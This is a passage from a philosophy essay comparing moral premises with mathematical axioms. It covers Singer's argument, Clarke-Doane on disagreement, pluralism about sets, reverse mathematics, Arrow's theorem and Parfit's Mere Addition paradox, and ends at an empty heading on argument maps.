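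The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no detectable difference between those who saw the footage and those who didn't. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of the purchases the researchers could trace, and the fall may have been larger among students who saw the footage. Meat purchases did not fall in a comparison group without the lesson. The purchase figures came from only 113 of the 730 students, but Jalil and colleagues also found in a separate 2020 study that students bought less meat after being taught about it.

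So some people accept a conclusion that requires them to give something up, and upsetting footage doesn't seem necessary to change their opinions, though it may have more effect on what they buy. But the experiments can't show that they were right to accept it, because a skilful lesson with a false premise might have worked just as well, and no group studied the case for eating meat. The topic was also favourable. According to UC Riverside (2020), the researchers picked meat partly because people's opinions about it change easily and philosophers largely agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better.

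The control group in the first experiment had studied charitable giving, the subject of Singer's 1972 article. On the questionnaire, their answers about giving did not differ from those of the students who had discussed meat in class.

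## Are moral premises worse off than mathematical axioms?

A mathematical proof shows only what follows from its axioms, and Singer's conclusion follows just as strictly from his first three lines. James Rachels thought that ethics has nothing like mathematical proof, but he can be right only if mathematical axioms have some advantage over moral premises such as Singer's line 2, that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

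### Are axioms self-evident?

Mathematical axioms are traditionally thought to be better off than moral premises because they are self-evident. If they are, a proof from them shows that its conclusion is true. Clarke-Doane considers several meanings of "self-evident" and argues that mathematical axioms do no better than moral premises on any of them.

Suppose a claim is self-evident if everyone who understands it believes it. Arithmetic fails this test, because the philosopher of mathematics Hartry Field understands it but is an error theorist about it: he thinks there are no numbers, so statements about them are not literally true. Ethics has error theorists too, but even if we leave them out of both fields, not everyone else agrees about the axioms of mathematics. George Boolos, who defended the axiom of replacement by its consequences, did not think it unreasonable to believe that some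 set has no set of all its subsets, which contradicts an axiom of ZFC.

Hermann Weyl, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century, rejected the least upper bound principle, on which calculus rests. According to this principle, any nonempty collection of real numbers that has an upper bound has a smallest one. For example, 1.5 and 1.42 are both upper bounds for the numbers whose square is less than 2, since no number in that collection is larger, and the smallest upper bound is √2. Weyl thought it incoherent to define a thing by referring to a collection it belongs to, as "the smallest of the upper bounds" does.

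Only an error theorist would deny that 1 + 1 = 2 or that burning babies for fun is wrong, but Clarke-Doane adds that such safe claims support very little. For example, Edward Nelson could consistently accept that 1 + 1 = 2 and reject mathematical induction.

Mathematicians also disagree about which axioms look plausible. So the axioms may not all count as self-evident, even if a self-evident claim only has to look plausible to everyone who considers it, including people who reject it for theoretical reasons. The axiom of foundation, another part of ZFC, rules out sets that are members of themselves. Boolos called such sets pathological. Peter Aczel, who developed a theory that allows them, thought that excluding them held back exciting new ideas, and some computer scientists and linguists now find them useful. Insisting that everyone *ought* to find the axioms plausible would assume the very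 advantage over moral premises that we were looking for.

### Counting the people who disagree

The philosopher Brian Leiter has written that persistent disagreement about foundations distinguishes moral theory from mathematics, at least in degree. This seems undeniable if we go by the number of people who disagree, because millions argue about abortion and hardly anybody argues about sets of subsets. Clarke-Doane objects that most people have no opinion about the axioms. Suppose that 200 people have a considered view on some axiom and 60 of them reject it, while 200 million have a view on some moral claim and 60 million reject it. The moral dispute involves a million times as many people, but 30 per cent reject the claim in both cases, so the axiom is no more self-evident. He adds that disagreement is notorious among the few mathematicians who have views on which axioms are true.

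He is right that the number of people doesn't matter, but the proportion is hard to measure. His evidence about mathematicians comes from quotations, not a survey, and the people he would have to survey are those who chose to study whether the axioms are true. A mathematician who finds the axiom of choice obvious has little reason to spend years on that question, so those who do are probably more sceptical than most. In ethics, nearly every adult has views, whether or not they find the subject puzzling. If we instead counted everyone who uses the axiom of choice, we would find very few sceptics, but many of these people have never thought about it. Donald Martin, who proved several of the main theorems about determinacy, suspects that individual mathematicians often accept an axiom just because they know it is standard.

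The proportion of doubters also depends on the claim. Doubts about large infinite sets are common among specialists, while only a handful of people, such as Nelson, have doubted that every whole number has a successor. Moral claims vary in the same way. Fewer people doubt that burning babies is wrong than doubt line 2 of Singer's argument.

Clarke-Doane has a better argument about the quality of the disagreement. People's moral views often follow their religion or their interests. A reader who rejects line 2 saves a good deal of money, which gives us some reason to discount their opinion. Rejecting the axiom of foundation has no financial benefit, so disputes about axioms are harder to explain away as bias. He concludes that they cast *more* doubt on the axioms than ordinary moral disputes cast on moral premises. But this argument applies to only part of moral disagreement. Timmerman's objection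 to line 2 doesn't depend on wanting to keep his money, and Singer and his critics have read the same arguments.

### What mathematicians do agree on

In practice, mathematicians agree with one another more than almost any other academics do. Ash and Clarke-Doane's *Intuition and Observation* describes what happens when someone questions a result. Algebraic geometers can usually check a proof in their field without thinking about set theory. If the question concerns background assumptions, they can consult outside experts, and in the last resort logicians can determine whether the theorem follows from ZFC, whereas moral philosophers have no comparable way to settle disputes.

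Ash and Clarke-Doane compare this agreement to that of chess players, who all accept the rules without believing that they describe anything. Philosophers could agree in the same way if they adopted Singer's first three lines as rules, derived conclusions from them and refused to discuss whether they are true. They would soon have many results, but a student who wanted to know how much to give to charity would learn nothing from those results.

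The chess comparison is less convincing for the parts of mathematics that don't depend on disputed axioms. Franklin (2021), in *'Let no-one ignorant of geometry…'*, argues that we should compare ethics with these parts instead of with higher set theory. His example is a puzzle about Königsberg, where seven bridges connected two islands and two riverbanks. The citizens noticed that nobody could take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once, and Leonhard Euler proved that they were right in the eighteenth century. Whenever a walker passes through a piece of land, she uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. A piece of land with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends. All four pieces of land had an odd number, but a walk has only one start and one end. The proof doesn't use the axiom of choice, and someone who rejects most of set theory can still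 accept it.

Franklin thinks ethics has a core like this, made up of claims about what has worth rather than rules about how to act. Two of these claims are that suffering is terrible and that people are of equal worth. Plato would probably have accepted Euler's proof within a few minutes, but Franklin points out that Plato and Aristotle had hardly any notion that people are of equal worth, and that slave-owning societies denied it. Singer also rejects Franklin's version of equality, because he counts interests equally, whoever has them, instead of persons.

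A more serious difficulty for the comparison is that the moral claims everyone accepts solve very few of the problems people care about, while agreed mathematics can solve an enormous number, including problems nobody has thought of yet. We can know that burning babies for fun is wrong and that a man should save a child drowning in a pond, and still have no idea how much of our income to give away.

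Wei Dai's essay *Morality Isn't Logical* describes another form of this contrast. If the axioms are consistent, we can accept the conclusion of a verified proof without worrying that someone will prove the opposite. Moral arguments are often overturned by other moral arguments. Dai suspects that someone thinking about fairness may be "taking a random walk" from one conclusion to another, depending on their mood and the order in which they hear the arguments. The experiments in which philosophers' answers changed with the order of the puzzles give this suspicion some support.

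Most such reversals, though, happen because people change their premises. As long as a reader accepts Singer's first three lines, no later argument can make line 4 false. Mathematicians avoid random walks largely because they keep their axioms fixed from year to year, and they lose this protection when they debate the axioms themselves. Dai seems to accept this. When a commenter objected that the Pythagoreans had also quarrelled about numbers before anyone defined them properly, Dai answered that he was claiming only that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality, and that doing so may be impossible. Asked for another subject that might be like this, he suggested the question of which sets really exist.

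### Mathematics in science

The philosopher Gilbert Harman (not the Harman who defended relying on intuitions) thought that mathematics has a kind of evidence that ethics lacks. Physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, and an observation is evidence for whatever best explains it, so observations indirectly support mathematics. Harman could find no observation that we need a moral principle to explain.

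Hartry Field challenged the part about mathematics. When physicists use a function to explain the moon's orbit, nobody thinks the function moves the moon. He argued that a good explanation should refer only to features of the physical system itself, and that references to numbers are shorthand for such an explanation. For example, we can say that one stretch of space is as long as another instead of giving both lengths in metres. Whether all of physics can be rewritten this way is disputed. Clarke-Doane adds that physicists demand evidence before they accept a new particle, but they introduce whatever function is convenient, and often several others would work as well. This would be strange if observations were their reason for believing in functions.

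Even if Field is wrong, Harman's argument covers only as much mathematics as science needs. W. V. Quine, who popularized this kind of argument, accepted that limit. He regarded infinite sizes that science has no use for as "mathematical recreation", although ZFC implies that many of them exist. So physics offers no support for the axiom of replacement, let alone for Woodin cardinals.

Clarke-Doane concedes that Harman is probably right about ethics. Some philosophers have suggested that slavery was abolished partly because it was wrong, but an explanation that mentions only how slaves suffered and what people believed about it seems to work just as well. In physics there is usually no rival explanation without mathematics. Some mathematical claims, mostly ones that hardly anyone disputes, therefore have better empirical support than any moral claim.

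Ethics seems better off than mathematics in another respect. Numbers, if they exist, can't affect our senses or our brains, so it is hard to explain how our beliefs about them could be reliable. Clarke-Doane points out that moral claims are about people and actions, which do affect us. Wrongness itself may cause nothing, but the same could be said of being a restaurant, and nobody thinks our beliefs about restaurants are mysterious. However, once we know that a place serves meals to customers for money, there is nothing further to find out about whether it is a restaurant, whereas readers of Timmerman's story know everything relevant about Lisa, the woman who passes hundreds of drowning children on her way to the bank, and still disagree about whether she may stop rescuing them. Clarke-Doane replies that some philosophers doubt that there are restaurants, because they think that only elementary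 particles exist. But these philosophers can identify places that serve meals as easily as anyone else, so their doubt hardly resembles the disagreement about Lisa.

### Observations and intuitions

Set theorists who defend axioms by their consequences often say that they reason as scientists do, with intuitions in place of observations. Ash and Clarke-Doane think the comparison fails because scientists agree on what they observe. For example, most astronomers believe that dark matter makes up about a quarter of the universe. A minority think that it doesn't exist and that the laws of gravity need changing, but they accept the same measurements as the majority.

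This is true even where scientists disagree about fundamentals. At a workshop of experts on quantum mechanics, the physicist Max Tegmark took an informal poll on how to interpret the theory. Thirteen voted for the Copenhagen interpretation, eight for many worlds and nine for various others, while eighteen were undecided or rejected all the options. Yet all the main interpretations are attempts to explain the same experimental results.

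People working on the foundations of mathematics have different intuitions. Some set theorists find it implausible that Gödel's constructible sets are all the sets there are, while Ronald Jensen, a leading expert on them, finds the idea attractive. Harvey Friedman says that many mathematicians, himself included, have no intuitions about complicated sets of real numbers. Ash and Clarke-Doane contrast this with colour blindness. A colour-blind scientist accepts that she is colour-blind and doesn't think her colleagues are imagining the colours they report, whereas a mathematician with unusual intuitions usually thinks there is nothing wrong with those intuitions.

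They also doubt that a vote could determine whose intuitions are right. We can expect people to be fairly good at perceiving their surroundings, because ancestors who weren't would have had trouble surviving. So when most observers agree that something is in front of them, their agreement is evidence that it is there. We have no similar reason to expect true beliefs about infinite sets to be popular, and intuitions about axioms often seem to depend on where someone went to graduate school.

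Ash and Clarke-Doane conclude that mathematical axioms are in the same position as the premises of philosophy, including ethics. Two careful people can reach different reflective equilibria in ethics, one keeping line 2 and the other keeping Lisa's evenings at the theatre. If Ash and Clarke-Doane are right, this is not a defect peculiar to ethics, because set theorists who start from different intuitions can also end up with different axioms. But this does little to help Singer. The argument narrows the gap between ethics and set theory only by casting doubt on set theory, so it gives a reader who doubts line 2 no reason to believe it.

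Ash and Clarke-Doane also go too far when they say that no mathematical claims are safe from serious dispute. Their examples are people who deny that every number has a successor or that 2¹⁰⁰ exists. None of these people gets a different answer when multiplying 83 by 97. Calculations like this are agreed data, and we can produce as many more as we like. We can also use them to test axioms, since we would reject an axiom that implied a wrong answer. But they don't help us choose between axioms that imply the same answers, as the axiom of choice and its rivals apparently do.

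Ethics also has some agreed data, such as the judgement that the man should wade into the pond. That judgement can't decide between the disputed principles either, because line 2, Singer's weaker principle and a version with an exception for Lisa all imply it. But two people who do a new calculation correctly always get the same result, whereas people disagreed about Timmerman's new case. In this respect moral premises are worse off than the axioms of arithmetic, though perhaps not worse off than the axiom of foundation.

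### Why not accept both?

Mathematicians can also deal with a disagreement about axioms by accepting both sides. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. In hyperbolic geometry, infinitely many do. People once argued about which geometry was right, but in pure mathematics nobody does any more, because each is correct for its own kind of space.

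Pluralists think the same about sets. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins believes there are many universes of sets, with the continuum hypothesis true in some and false in others. The philosopher Mark Balaguer holds that every mathematical object that could exist does exist, so every consistent theory correctly describes some of them. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, argues that realists about mathematics can therefore treat a dispute over axioms as a dispute over which sets are most interesting or useful to study. She only has to show that pluralism is a coherent option, because if it is, disagreement among mathematicians about an axiom doesn't show that any of them is mistaken.

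Jonas denies that moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, have this option. Suppose Peter thinks that someone who murders for pleasure deserves to die, and Mary thinks they deserve life in prison. We might say that each is right in a different "moral universe". If these universes are cultures, moral truth depends on people's attitudes, which realists deny. If each is a complete and consistent set of moral facts, she says, a realist has to hold that only one of them is correct.

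This last step proves less than it seems to. Woodin could say just as firmly that only one universe of sets is correct, and Jonas doesn't think this rules out pluralism about sets. Clarke-Doane's later work also separates realism from what he calls objectivity. Realism about a subject means that its truths don't depend on us, while objectivity means that when two people disagree, at most one can be right. Geometry can have realism without objectivity, because two people who disagree about the parallel postulate can both be right, each about a different kind of space, and neither kind depends on us. A moral realist could therefore believe in two kinds of "ought", one utilitarian and one Kantian, each with its own facts.

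Jonas's stronger argument is that we use moral claims to decide what to do, and a person can't follow two codes that conflict. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, agrees that this is where the two subjects differ. He says practical questions demand unique answers, whereas we can treat a disagreement about the axiom of choice like one about the parallel postulate. One set theorist can prove theorems assuming choice while another proves theorems assuming that every set of real numbers is determined, but Lisa can't both go to the theatre this evening and not go.

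Ash and Clarke-Doane show that adding more moral facts doesn't help a person decide what to do. Suppose that she ought to stay and save children in the utilitarian sense, but ought to go in some other sense. If she asks which sense she ought to use, the answer is the utilitarian one in the utilitarian sense, and the other one in the other sense. She could know all these facts and still not know what to do. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions have a kind of objectivity that mathematical questions lack, but only because facts do not settle them.

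### Objections to the pluralist difference

Franklin rejects the comparison between set theory and geometry. He thinks the parallel postulate is neither true nor false until someone says which space it is about, just as "the plane has a finite number of points" is true of some mathematical planes and false of others. But he thinks people who argue over the axiom of choice are talking about the same sets. A pluralist would answer that nobody has managed to say precisely enough which sets those are.

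Consistency may also not be enough to make a theory true of something. By Gödel's second theorem, if ZFC is consistent, we can add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. But the new theory then falsely states that a contradiction can be derived from ZFC. Ash and Clarke-Doane recognise this problem and ask whether pluralists need a stricter test than consistency. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, avoids it by making arithmetic an exception and accepting that there is only one set of whole numbers. This exception matters for checking proofs because formal proofs can be coded as numbers, so whether one exists is a question about whole numbers and has the same answer for everyone.

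Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, questions the other half of the comparison. She agrees that Lisa can't settle what to do by saying that she ought to stay in one sense of "ought" but not in another. But she asks why choosing one moral code should commit anyone to thinking that it fits the facts better than its rivals. A driver has to keep to the left or the right, but needn't believe that either is the true side. If moral choices are like this, the need to act doesn't rule out pluralism about ethics.

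Berry also doubts that Lisa could know what she ought to do and still wonder whether to do it. Perhaps anyone who understands "ought" and sincerely judges that she ought to stay already intends to stay, unless she is weak-willed or still torn. Learning that other people use a different "ought" might make Lisa reconsider whether she ought to stay, but she would not be choosing between two kinds of "ought". This is a plausible account of how a person makes up her mind, but it doesn't show that Lisa's conclusion is better than the one she would have reached with the other concept.

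The driving example also differs from most moral disputes in that drivers are happy to keep to either side as long as everyone else does the same. Peter and Mary each care which sentence the murderer gets. If they sit on the jury that has to choose it, they may agree that each answer is correct by one moral code, but they will still have to decide whether he dies.

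## What can be established while the premises stay disputed?

Jurors who disagree about a sentence may still agree about what each juror's principles imply. Mathematicians have built a field of research on this kind of agreement. They study which theorems need a given axiom, and people can check the results in the same way whether or not they accept the axiom.

### From theorem back to axiom

Pythagoras's theorem follows from the parallel postulate and Euclid's other postulates. Conversely, the parallel postulate follows from Pythagoras's theorem and the other postulates. Logicians call a proof from a theorem back to an axiom a reversal. Because of this reversal, someone who accepts Euclid's other postulates but doubts the parallel postulate can't prove Pythagoras's theorem without relying on the parallel postulate.

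The axiom of choice has a short reversal. Zermelo used the axiom to prove that every set has a well-ordering. If we start from that theorem instead and have infinitely many pairs of socks, we can well-order the set of all the socks and choose the first sock in each pair. The same method works for any collection of non-empty sets, so the theorem implies the axiom.

The background assumptions of a reversal, called its base theory, have to be weak. If a base theory proves two statements, or refutes both, it also proves that they are equivalent, but that proof doesn't show how they are connected. The equivalences above are informative because the other postulates don't settle the parallel postulate, and the other axioms of set theory don't settle choice.

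In a 1974 talk, Harvey Friedman, the logician who asked Esenin-Volpin about powers of two, proposed looking for reversals throughout ordinary mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) traces the field to that talk. The field's formal language, second-order arithmetic, refers only to whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. It can still express statements about fractions and real numbers, because a whole number can code a fraction, and a set of whole numbers can code a sequence of fractions that converges to a real number.

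The usual base theory, RCA₀, consists of basic arithmetic, a limited form of induction and an axiom about which sets exist. Under this axiom, a set exists if a computer could decide which numbers belong to it, perhaps using sets we already have.

That is too weak to prove the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result in first-year analysis. The theorem is that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a subsequence that converges. For example, the sequence 0.9, −0.9, 0.99, −0.99 and so on does not converge, but its positive terms converge to 1. To prove the theorem, we cut the interval that contains the sequence in half, keep a half that contains infinitely many terms, and repeat. No computer program can determine in general which half contains infinitely many terms, so we need a stronger axiom, arithmetical comprehension. Under this axiom, any condition that refers only to whole numbers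 determines a set, even if testing the condition means searching through all of them.

The reversal shows that nothing weaker will do. In outline, it runs:

1. Number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. To get the nth term of a sequence, run programs 0 to n for n steps each, and add up 1/2ᵏ for every program k that finishes. (Definition. A computer can calculate each term)
2. The terms never decrease and never exceed 2. So some subsequence has a limit L, and the whole sequence converges to L as well. (Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem)
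3. To find out whether program k ever finishes, go along the sequence, at least as far as the kth term, until a term is less than 1/2ᵏ below L. If program k hasn't finished by then, it never will, because that would push the sum above L. (Inference, from lines 1 and 2)
4. So a computer that can consult L can decide which programs finish, and the set of those programs exists. (Axiom of RCA₀)

Turing's work of 1936 implies that no computer can decide this without help, so the theorem yields a set that RCA₀ alone does not. If we repeat the argument with programs that can consult the sets obtained so far, we get the rest of arithmetical comprehension. Friedman published the equivalence in 1975, but Ernst Specker introduced the sequence in 1949.

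Five systems of increasing strength cover a large part of the results. For each system after RCA₀, the theorem in the last column is equivalent to the system's main axiom.

| System | Main axiom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | Sets that a computer can decide exist | It proves that a continuous curve from below zero to above zero crosses zero |
| WKL₀ | An infinite tree that branches at most two ways at each point has an infinite path | Gödel's completeness theorem, that every consistent theory has a model |
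| ACA₀ | Arithmetical comprehension | The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem |
| ATR₀ | We can repeat arithmetical comprehension along any well-ordering | An infinite game is determined if Player One can only win at some finite stage |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | A condition that refers once to all sets of whole numbers determines a set | The Cantor–Bendixson theorem, that an uncountable closed set consists of a perfect set and a countable remainder |

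Hermann Weyl could have used this table to see which theorems he could keep. He rejected the least upper bound principle but was willing to define sets by referring to whole numbers, which is roughly what ACA₀ allows. Someone who shares his views can therefore keep the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem and even the least upper bound principle for sequences, both of which are equivalent to arithmetical comprehension, but not the Cantor–Bendixson theorem.

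Logicians also know how much some of these steps add to the risk of contradiction. WKL₀ is consistent if RCA₀ is, so moving up to it adds none. Gentzen's consistency proof for Peano arithmetic covers ACA₀ too. Anyone who worries that the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem might lead to a contradiction therefore has as much reason to worry about Peano arithmetic.

### Conditions on voting

The closest moral parallel to a reversal is probably a theorem about majority rule that the American mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. Suppose people vote between two options, or abstain, and a rule turns every possible pattern of votes into a win for one option or a tie. May's conditions are:

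- Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everybody switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and somebody moves towards it, it wins.

Majority rule satisfies all of these, and May proved that no other rule does. Anonymity means that only the number of votes for each option can matter. If the numbers are equal, switching every vote to the other option leaves them unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. If some abstainers now vote for one option, positive responsiveness makes that option win. So the option with more votes always wins.

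An opponent of majority rule can see from this what to reject. Someone who wants a two-thirds majority for changes to the constitution gives the existing constitution an advantage, and so rejects neutrality. Someone who wants extra votes for the people most affected rejects anonymity. An opponent could also reject the framework, because votes don't show how much each person has at stake. If 51 people would slightly enjoy a bonfire and the smoke would make the other 49 ill, the bonfire still wins. The framework serves as the base theory here, and it includes moral assumptions.

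With three options, majority rule can fail to rank them consistently. Suppose one voter ranks them x, y, z, another y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem extends beyond majority rule. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) uses an equivalent version of his theorem based on cycles like this one.

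Arrow considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into a ranking for society. He set three conditions. If everyone prefers x to y, society must too (unanimity). Society's ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two (independence). No single person's preferences may always prevail (no dictator). If there are at least three options and finitely many voters, no rule meets all three conditions.

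A proof by Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann helps explain the result. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does. Unanimity makes the whole electorate decisive. Kirman and Sondermann showed that if a rule satisfies unanimity and independence, then however we split a decisive group in two, one of the parts is decisive. We can keep splitting the decisive part until it contains a single person, who is a dictator.

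With infinitely many voters, the splitting may never reach a single person, and Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that a rule can then meet all of Arrow's conditions. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh 2023) identifies which axioms these theorems need. Arrow's theorem is provable in RCA₀, and even in a weaker system of elementary calculation. Fishburn's theorem for countable societies is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension, so its proof needs the same axiom as the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem.

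Fishburn's theorem is little help to anyone designing an election, because no real electorate is infinite. Eastaugh's result about Arrow's theorem matters more, because it means that nobody can avoid the theorem by doubting the axiom of choice or similar assumptions. Anyone who wants to avoid it has to give up one of Arrow's conditions or change the framework. For example, a rule that gives each option points for its place on every ballot violates independence, and many people think independence is worth giving up.

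### The Mere Addition argument

Moral philosophers have found similar conflicts in comparing populations of different sizes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to accept this, since enough tiny amounts add up to more than any given total. Parfit's Mere Addition argument may commit everyone else to the same conclusion.

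Suppose we can measure welfare so that any life above 0 is worth living. Population A consists of 10 people at 100. In A+, those 10 people are at 101, and there are 10 more people at 20. In B, the same 20 people are all at 62. The argument runs:

1. A+ is better than A. (Addition premise: if everyone gains, and the only other change is that there are extra people with lives worth living, the result is better)
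2. B is better than A+. (Levelling premise: if the same people exist, and total welfare is higher and equally shared, the result is better. The total rises from 1,210 to 1,240)
3. So B is better than A. (Inference, using the premise that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z)

B doesn't sound repugnant, but we can treat it as a new A and repeat the steps. In each round of this table, the existing people gain one point, the population doubles, and everyone then moves to a level just above the average.

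| Starting population | After the addition | Average | After levelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 100 | 10 at 101 and 10 at 20 | 60.5 | 20 at 62 |
| 20 at 62 | 20 at 63 and 20 at 10 | 36.5 | 40 at 37 |
| 40 at 37 | 40 at 38 and 40 at 5 | 21.5 | 80 at 22 |
| 80 at 22 | 80 at 23 and 80 at 2 | 12.5 | 160 at 13 |
| 160 at 13 | 160 at 14 and 160 at 1 | 7.5 | 320 at 8 |

If the gains and the welfare of the added lives are small enough, further rounds bring everyone's welfare as close to 0 as we like. By transitivity, each population in the last column is better than the original 10 people at 100. Starting with ten billion people instead of ten gives Parfit's conclusion.

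One round is enough. We could add a million people at 1 to the 10 people at 101, then put everyone at 1.01, which raises the total. The philosopher Michael Huemer, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, defends it with an argument of this kind. But a reader might accept the levelling premise when people drop from 101 to 62 and reject it when they drop to 1.01. The repeated version is harder to resist because no one loses more than half their welfare in any round.

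To avoid the conclusion, we have to deny a premise, and each denial has other consequences:

| Response | What it denies | What else it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Rank populations by average welfare | The addition premise | If everyone is in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony makes things better |
| Count a new life as an improvement only if it is above a critical level, such as 25 | The addition premise | Adding 20 people at 20 is worse than adding one person at −50 |
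| Give special weight to the best lives | The levelling premise | An unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with more welfare |
| Deny that "better than" is transitive | The inference to line 3 | If A, A+ and B are all available, whichever we choose, another is better |
| Accept the Repugnant Conclusion | The judgement that the original population is better | A vast number of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent ones |

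The critical-level figures come from subtracting 25 from the welfare of each new person. Twenty people at 20 then count as −100 in total, and one person at −50 counts as −75.

A series of theorems by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius makes it unlikely that a cleverer theory could avoid all of these consequences. In a version from 2000, he showed that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets a few modest conditions has at least one of three unwelcome results. The first is the Repugnant Conclusion. The second is that adding people whose lives are not worth living can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. The third is that a population can be better than another of the same size that has more welfare and perfect equality. One of the conditions is that, of two populations of the same size, the one in which everybody is better off is better. He later proved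 similar theorems from weaker conditions.

Kunen proved that Reinhardt's axiom conflicts with the axiom of choice, but his proof doesn't determine which to reject. These theorems in population ethics also leave open which premise to reject, and the candidates there are closer in plausibility.

### Weakening transitivity

Larry Temkin and others have responded to Parfit's argument by giving up transitivity. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2023) used Isabelle to test whether this response requires giving up transitivity entirely. Their version of the argument, like Parfit's, keeps the original people at the same level when the others are added. Its premises are that A is better than B, that A+ is at least as good as A, and that B is better than A+. The logic is dyadic, so "A+ is at least as good as A" means that A+ is permissible in a choice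 between the two.

Isabelle proved that the three premises contradict each other if the ranking of possible worlds is transitive and the best worlds are those at least as good as every alternative. When transitivity was dropped, Nitpick found a model with three worlds that satisfies the premises. Weaker conditions were also tested, including acyclicity, which rules out only loops in which each world is strictly better than the next. The premises are consistent with acyclicity. For example, suppose each population has a single world, A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ and A are equally good. This ranking has no such loop, because A+ and A are tied.

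Another condition allows ties to be intransitive when people cannot notice small differences. Adding one grain of sugar to a cup of tea doesn't noticeably change its taste, but adding a thousand does. This condition still leads to a contradiction, so it doesn't help someone who wants to blame the paradox on imperceptible differences.

They also considered requiring strict betterness to be transitive while letting ties be intransitive. This is consistent with the premises on one definition of "best", but not if each population has only one world. In that case, A would be better than B and B better than A+, so A would have to be better than A+, which contradicts the premise that A+ is at least as good as A. Their results imply that this approach works only if some worlds cannot be compared with others, or there are infinitely many worlds. Someone who just wanted to weaken transitivity a little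 would therefore have to accept a substantial further commitment.

The version with numbers is harder to escape. The original people go from 100 to 101, so A+ is strictly better than A, and the three judgements form a loop that acyclicity forbids. Acyclicity then doesn't help either, unless we again allow incomparable or infinitely many worlds. The extra point of welfare therefore closes the simplest way out they found.

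Parent and Benzmüller don't claim to have solved the paradox. They leave it to moral philosophers to say whether their work makes the Repugnant Conclusion more or less attractive.

### How bad is the conclusion?

For decades, many philosophers treated the Repugnant Conclusion as a refutation of any theory that implied it. In 2021 twenty-nine philosophers and economists argued in a short joint statement in *Utilitas*, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding the conclusion. They agreed on this even though some of them think the conclusion is true, some are unsure, and others think it doesn't make sense. They also worried that the field had given too much attention to one consideration when governments need practical guidance on policies that affect population.

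The statement is not evidence that the conclusion is true, and its signatories are not a random sample of the field. Torbjörn Tännsjö, for instance, had long defended the conclusion. But the statement is relevant to how a reader uses the table of responses. A reader who rules out the last row must choose among the others, while one who treats it as a drawback can weigh it against the drawback of saying that more agony makes things better. Most mathematicians came to treat Banach and Tarski's theorem as a drawback, in this case of the axiom of choice.

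### Argument maps

A philosopher can set out consequences like these in an argument map, a diagram in which boxes stand for claims and lines show which claims support or oppose others (*Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*, 2015). In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), Cullen, Fan and colleagues put claims that support a conclusion only in combination under one bracket labelled "because", and claims that support it independently under separate brackets. Objections go under a bracket labelled "however". A dashed border marks a premise that the argument needs but the text leaves out.

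In a map of the Mere Addition argument, one bracket beneath the conclusion that B is better than A groups three claims: A+ is better than A, B is better than A+, and "better than" is transitive. Transitivity would often have a dashed border, since people tend to assume it without saying so. The fall in average welfare from 100 to 60.5 goes under the claim that A+ is better than A, as an objection. The shared bracket shows that the conclusion depends on all three claims together, so a successful objection to any one of them defeats the argument. If each claim had its own bracket, the other two would still support the conclusion.

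The philosopher Gregor Betz has studied which positions an argument map leaves open. He treats a position as marking each claim true or false. A position is coherent if it never combines true premises with the false conclusion of a valid argument and never gives a claim and its denial the same mark. The three premises and the conclusion of the Mere Addition argument allow 16 combinations, and the only incoherent one marks every premise true and the conclusion false. The conclusion is true in 8 of the remaining 15, or about 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the argument. Betz uses such proportions to measure how strongly a debate supports a claim.

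Counting coherent positions may understate the force of an argument that has troubled philosophers for forty years, because the count gives every position the same weight, including ones that nobody would hold. The result therefore isn't the probability that the conclusion is true. The argument has more force for someone who already accepts the premises, because their only coherent option is to accept the conclusion. Adding arguments to the map rules out more positions, and in Betz's computer simulations the parties tend to move closer together as a debate goes on. Real opponents can also introduce new premises, which open up new positions.

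*Elenchus* (2026) treats a position as a list of claims that a person asserts and a list of claims they deny. When a critic says that the two lists conflict, the person can withdraw a claim from either list or dispute the conflict. Suppose someone asserts that A+ is better than A and that B is better than A+, but denies that B is better than A. Temkin could dispute the conflict, since he thinks "better than" isn't transitive. But someone who also asserts that it is transitive has to withdraw something.

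### Do maps improve reasoning?

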